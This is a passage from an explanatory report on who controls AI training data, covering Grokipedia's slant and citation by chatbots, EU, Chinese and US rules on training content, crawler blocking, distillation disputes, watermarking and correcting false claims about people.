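A conservative with a score of 0.5 therefore moves right by about 0.18, and a liberal at −0.6 moves left by about 0.07. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' positions rather than favouring a party. But the formula also includes a general shift to the right, so a politician with a score of zero moves right by 0.067, and only those below about −0.3 move left.

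This doesn't show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral. The shift could mean that Grokipedia leans right, that Wikipedia leans left, or both. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison that found mostly left-leaning framing in both, with Grokipedia modestly further right, which gives Musk's complaint some support. The classifier Koch and Posztos used also can't always distinguish sentences that describe a politician's views from sentences that endorse them.

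Koch and Posztos looked for direct favouritism by Musk, which would be a more serious problem. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 showed a shift of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money. That difference could easily be due to chance. A subtler influence is still possible, because xAI chooses Grok's training and instructions, and outsiders can't inspect those choices.

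### Has any model learned from Grokipedia?

Chatbots cite Grokipedia in their answers. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. The newspaper chose the questions, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users would see Grokipedia cited. DiResta and Robertson cite a count by the search-analytics company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations across AI systems by March, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 70 times as many.

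As with the Pravda network, these citations are evidence of retrieval, not training. Musk's June 2025 post shows that he intended to retrain Grok on rewritten text, but not that xAI did so or that the text included Grokipedia.

The test suggested for the Pravda network would also work for Grokipedia, using errors that appear only there, such as the invented details in Adair's biography. One match would prove little, because another model might also confuse two people called Bill Adair. If a model repeated dozens of unrelated errors, and an earlier version trained before October 2025 repeated none, Grokipedia would be a likely source. Even then, the model might have learned the errors from other pages whose authors had copied a chatbot's answer.

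## What say do governments, rights holders and the public have?

Wikipedia's editors and xAI decide what goes into their encyclopedias, but not what other developers train on. Governments can set conditions on training data, site owners can block crawlers or sell access, and AI companies can forbid customers from training on their models' answers. Individuals have much less power, even over what a model outputs about them. Most of these powers concern disclosure, viewpoint or ownership, and few involve checking whether a statement is true.

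### The EU's training summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which power chatbots and many other tools, to publish a summary of their training content. This includes developers of open-weight models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

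The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers have to disclose. They must name the large public datasets they used, say whether they trained on users' conversations, and list the web domains that supplied the most content to their own crawlers. Large companies list the top 10% of domains, and smaller ones the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. Developers give the total amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the amounts for two models in that range could differ 10,000-fold.

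Developers must declare generated data too. If they trained a model on another model's outputs, they have to name that model, or describe it if it isn't on the market. The rule covers distillation and RL with a model as judge, but not using a model to "clean or enrich" data. A developer might argue that this exception includes rewriting web pages. The template is also unclear about a model that trains on its own majority answers, because it refers to the outputs of "another AI model". AI text that a crawler collects by accident doesn't count as synthetic data, since nobody made it for the developer.

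Developers don't have to state in the template how much of the training text was synthetic or whether anyone checked it. They describe how they removed illegal content, but not how they selected text for quality, which the Commission protects as confidential business information. A member of the public probably couldn't find out whether a model was trained on the travel site that gives 1931 for the footbridge. A site that small would rarely make the list of top domains, and a developer who got its pages from Common Crawl only has to name Common Crawl. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders' questions about particular sites, but doesn't require it.

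The European Federation of Journalists objects in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* that the template discloses too little for authors to enforce their rights. Details of the filters would reveal more about what a model treats as knowledge than a longer list of domains would.

Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor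 joined informal talks with the Office.

This rule governs disclosure. A developer could train a model entirely on false statements and still comply with it by describing the sources honestly.

### China's rules on content

China regulates the content of training text. It has no single AI law, but its measures for generative AI services have applied since 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A national standard in effect since 1 November 2025 sets out the detailed requirements, which regulators can use when they register AI services for the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), and considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

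Under the standard, developers sample each source, such as a website or dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they can't use the source. They sample again after collection, then filter everything they keep. The standard also suggests that assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand and that at least 96% pass.

The standard counts 29 kinds of content as illegal or unhealthy, including discrimination, copyright infringement and invasions of privacy, but also calls to overthrow the socialist system and content that harms the national image. "False and harmful information" is one of the 29, but inaccuracy alone is listed separately, as a risk for services such as medical advice, and doesn't count towards the 5% limit. A site that gives the wrong year for the footbridge would therefore pass, while a site with accurate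 reports that embarrass the government might fail. The limit applies to whole sources, so a developer would have to drop a news site if 6% of its articles were forbidden, including any local history in the other 94%.

The standard does address truth elsewhere, requiring developers to improve how well answers match "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", though mainstream views can be wrong. Developers must also check a sample of each batch of human-labelled training data for accuracy. They relabel the batch if they find errors and discard it if they find illegal content.

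A separate standard for training data took effect on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* notes that the draft treated criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem, but CSET had not found a public copy of the final text.

China has also had rules for AI companions since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional contact, but not ordinary question-answering or work assistants. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), training data must conform to core socialist values and developers must guard against data poisoning. Developers who train on synthetic data must assess its safety, but the rules don't mention checking whether it is true.

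### The US order on neutrality

A US order of July 2025 applies only to language models that the federal government buys. It requires them to be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", as CDO Magazine summarises it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memo from the director of the government's budget office, explains how agencies must apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules, according to GovExec (2025).

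The memo tells agencies that models should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, so a model that followed it would say that sources disagree about the footbridge's date. But the order itself, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also governs viewpoint. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, which takes a side in a political dispute while asking for neutrality. The memo is more restrained, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that it uses "woke" only in the order's title.

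The memo gives agencies little power over training. They may ask companies for training summaries and evaluation scores, but not model weights. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages their operators to follow it. A company could probably comply by giving the government's version of a model different instructions, without changing its training. It might instead change the model for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions.

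| Rule | Who has to comply | Status in December 2026 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Disclosure |
| Chinese standard for generative AI | Providers of AI services to the public in China | In effect since November 2025 | Viewpoint and safety, with some checks on accuracy |
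| Chinese rules on AI companions | Providers of companion services in China | In force since July 2026 | Viewpoint and safety |
| US order on neutrality | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Agencies' deadline passed in March 2026 | Viewpoint and the accuracy of answers |

### Blocking crawlers and selling access

Before training begins, site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should not visit. The file is only a request that crawlers can ignore, but EU copyright law gives it more weight. Under that law, developers may generally copy public text for data mining without permission unless the rights holder has reserved that right in an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one.

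The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) adds that companies can promise to obey robots.txt by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. Both companies still have to follow the law. The Chinese standard also forbids developers to collect pages that robots.txt blocks.

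If a site blocks a crawler, the crawler can still take the site's articles from other sites that have copied them. The Commission has been studying a registry that would recognise protected works by a digital fingerprint, wherever they appear. Neither a block nor a registry would remove anything from a model that has already trained on the text. When the Commission wrote its reply, the EU's Court of Justice was also considering the scope of the EU opt-out, in case C-250/25.

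Blocking AI crawlers can make the text that remains available for training less accurate. If a town's archive blocks crawlers but travel sites that give the wrong year for a local event don't, developers will collect only the wrong year. Publishers who paid reporters or archivists have the most reason to block crawlers, while a propaganda network like Pravda wants crawlers to visit.

Publishers can also sell access. Reddit reportedly gets $60 million to $70 million from each of its deals with OpenAI and Google, according to *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026). Few newcomers could pay that for one source. The public learns little about such deals from the EU's summaries, in which a developer only has to say that it has licensed data and give the type of data, such as text or images.

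Klonick and DiResta are also concerned about which private records come up for sale. In August 2026, Google bid $10 million and won a bankruptcy auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, a failed US carrier, including about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The sale wasn't final when they wrote, and Google had promised to remove personal information first. A working company is unlikely to sell its emails, so what models learn about how businesses operate may come disproportionately from companies that failed. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody outside Google can say how much weight such data would get in training.

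### Who may learn from a model's answers?

AI companies restrict the use of their own outputs too. Large US developers' terms generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking its terms by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to US lawmakers that month. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because the accusing company holds the logs.

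AI companies have a reasonable case for restricting training on their models' answers. Collecting those answers costs far less than developing the model, and a model trained on them can copy the original's skills without its safeguards. But the same companies trained their own models on much text whose writers never agreed to that use. If the companies' terms hold, a developer can build a model from other people's writing and then decide who may train on its answers.

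That decision affects who can build good filters and verifiers, as well as who can imitate a model's style. Developers use strong models to write practice questions, as SYNTH's creators did with Gemini, to grade answers and to label web pages for quality. A company that owns a strong model can use it for all of this, but a competitor needs permission or an open-weight model with a suitable licence.

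Restrictions on distillation might benefit accuracy by keeping models more independent of one another. If every developer trained on the same teacher's answers, their models would tend to share its mistakes, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence that an answer is right. But contracts are a crude way to keep models independent, because they bind the person who opened the account, while a crawler can still pick up answers that other people posted online.

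The EU template could make hidden distillation riskier. A developer that trained on the outputs of a competitor's model would have to name that model in its public summary, so it would either admit a possible breach of contract or publish a false summary.

### Does old human text give a lasting advantage?

Large developers may have another advantage in the text they collected before generative AI spread in 2022. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that such text is becoming scarce. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers needed for sensitive instruments because later steel contained traces of radiation. Later web crawls contain AI text that filters can't reliably remove and that can contribute to model collapse. Companies that ran email, messaging or document services before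 2022 hold large private stores of this older text that a newcomer can't buy.

The second part of their argument is that the developer of a popular chatbot can use ratings from millions of people to improve it and attract more users, while a newcomer has few users and so gets little feedback. Developers have been extending this advantage. Since September 2025, Anthropic has been able to train on Claude.ai conversations unless users switch this off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Before that, users had to switch it on.

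Burden and colleagues doubt that competition law could fix this. Under EU law, a newcomer would have to prove that the data holder dominates a market and abuses its position by refusing access without justification. Such cases take years, and the holder can cite privacy, copyright or trade secrets. Germany has had a special rule on data access since 2021, but it has yet to prove effective.

They propose an international system of access instead. Holders of large uncontaminated datasets would have to share them with anyone who can show a need, in return for reasonable payment. A trusted body could hold the data, and a global fund could collect royalties and pass some of them to the main contributors. Newcomers might train on sensitive data where it is stored, without ever receiving a copy. Owners of popular AI platforms would also have to let competitors offer services on them, so that newcomers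 could reach users.

The evidence supports only part of this argument. Common Crawl's older snapshots are public, so a newcomer can still download much of the web as it was before ChatGPT. Experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that keeping such data while adding synthetic text prevents the worst damage. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues' results with rewritten pages suggest that checked or carefully rewritten synthetic text can also reduce how much human text a developer needs.

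But checking requires a source of information. In Yi and colleagues' digit experiment, most of the information probably came from a verifier that had seen far more real images than the generator. Whoever holds the real data could therefore keep their advantage by building a better verifier. In mathematics, a newcomer can use the same free proof checker as everyone else. Checking facts about the world requires a reliable record, which is scarce and may date from before or after 2022. A complete copy of the 2021 web might give the wrong year for the footbridge, and it can't contain anything that happened later.

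So a right of access would probably be most useful for private records that developers could use to check facts, and less useful for old web text. The advantage from user feedback is harder to judge, because developers don't publish how much it improves their models. A large store of ratings may also be better evidence of what users like than of what is true.

### Marking AI text

If AI text carried a reliable mark, developers could separate it from human text without relying on detectors. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

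A text watermark slightly changes a model's choice of words. In a common design, software uses the preceding words and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, and makes words from one half a little more likely. Someone with the key can count the favoured words. In a 200-word passage without a watermark, about 100 words should come from the favoured half, and the chance of 130 or more is below 1 in 50,000. In a 20-word passage, the same proportion is 13 words, and at least that many would occur by chance about 13% of the time. A watermark can therefore identify a long article but not a single sentence.

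Rewriting or translating the text can also erase the pattern, and people who run an open-weight model can usually turn the watermark off. If only the company that made the model has the key to read its watermark, that company can filter the model's outputs from its future training data, but newcomers can't filter them from theirs. EU law requires marks to work across systems as far as technically feasible, so shared detection tools would help.

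A provenance record is a signed note that a program attaches to a file, stating which tool created or changed it. OpenAI uses such records, called Content Credentials, along with a watermark named SynthID. By August 2026, it had extended these systems to audio and said text would follow as standards matured. Records suit images better than text, because a writer who pastes a paragraph into a web page leaves the record behind. The writer often has no duty to label the paragraph as AI-generated either. The EU's disclosure rule for publishers of AI text applies to matters of public interest, so it is unlikely to cover a paragraph on where to have lunch.

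Even perfect marks, like AI detectors, would only show how a text was produced, not whether it is true. Marks also couldn't help sort the unmarked text already online. Provenance may be more useful for identifying good sources. If the archive signed its record of the bridge's opening, a developer could confirm where the date came from and prefer the archive to three travel sites that had copied one another.

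### How could the public take part?

So far, the public has mostly had a say through consultations and complaints. The Commission received more than 430 responses before it drafted the training-summary template, and later took comments from 111 participants, including companies, rights holders' groups, academics and public authorities. Anyone can now report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, which has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. These channels help enforce existing duties, but they don't let people choose which sources a model learns from.

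Klonick and DiResta point out that AI answers have no "ingredient label". A useful label would state the main sources, the share of synthetic text and the kinds of checks it passed. Disclosures so far fall well short of this. PYMNTS found that Anthropic and another developer described their training data only in broad categories and named no datasets. Burden and colleagues propose a body to hold human data, which could go further and give contributors and readers seats on its board.

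The public can reasonably vote on which languages and subjects deserve more coverage, or on how sure a model should be before it answers. But voting is a poor way to settle a fact such as a date, because the many people who have read the wrong date on a travel site would outvote the one archivist who has seen the record.

### Correcting a false statement about a person

Someone who finds that a chatbot makes a false claim about them can start by checking where the claim comes from. If the chatbot cites a web page, they can ask the page's owner to correct it, which may fix the answer within days. If the error persists with web search turned off, it is probably in the model's weights or was a guess. It helps to ask several times in different words and save the answers, because the model may not repeat the claim every time.

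The next step is to contact the developer. EU data protection law gives people the right to demand that inaccurate personal data be corrected or deleted, and according to the Commission's notice, training summaries may help them use such rights. Anthropic, for example, explains how to make a request about personal data in its training material, including data from public websites. If the developer refuses, people in the EU can complain to their national data protection authority.

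The correction is hard to make even when the person has a legal right to it. A model has no entry for each person that an engineer can edit. The developer can remove a page from future training data, but that doesn't change the current model. It can block answers that mention the person's name, but this also blocks true statements and affects anyone with the same name, such as the two Bill Adairs whom Grokipedia confused. It could also train the correct fact into the model. Generating the documents to correct one fact each for 10,000 people would cost up to $800,000 by Slocum and colleagues' figures, excluding training. This method also requires thousands of documents about someone who may have wanted less text about themselves, and it might change what the model says about others.

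For most people, the practical remedy for a false claim is to publish a correction that crawlers can read and ask the developer to fix the error. A new model's training text may still include an old copy of the claim, so it makes sense to ask the chatbot again whenever one comes out.
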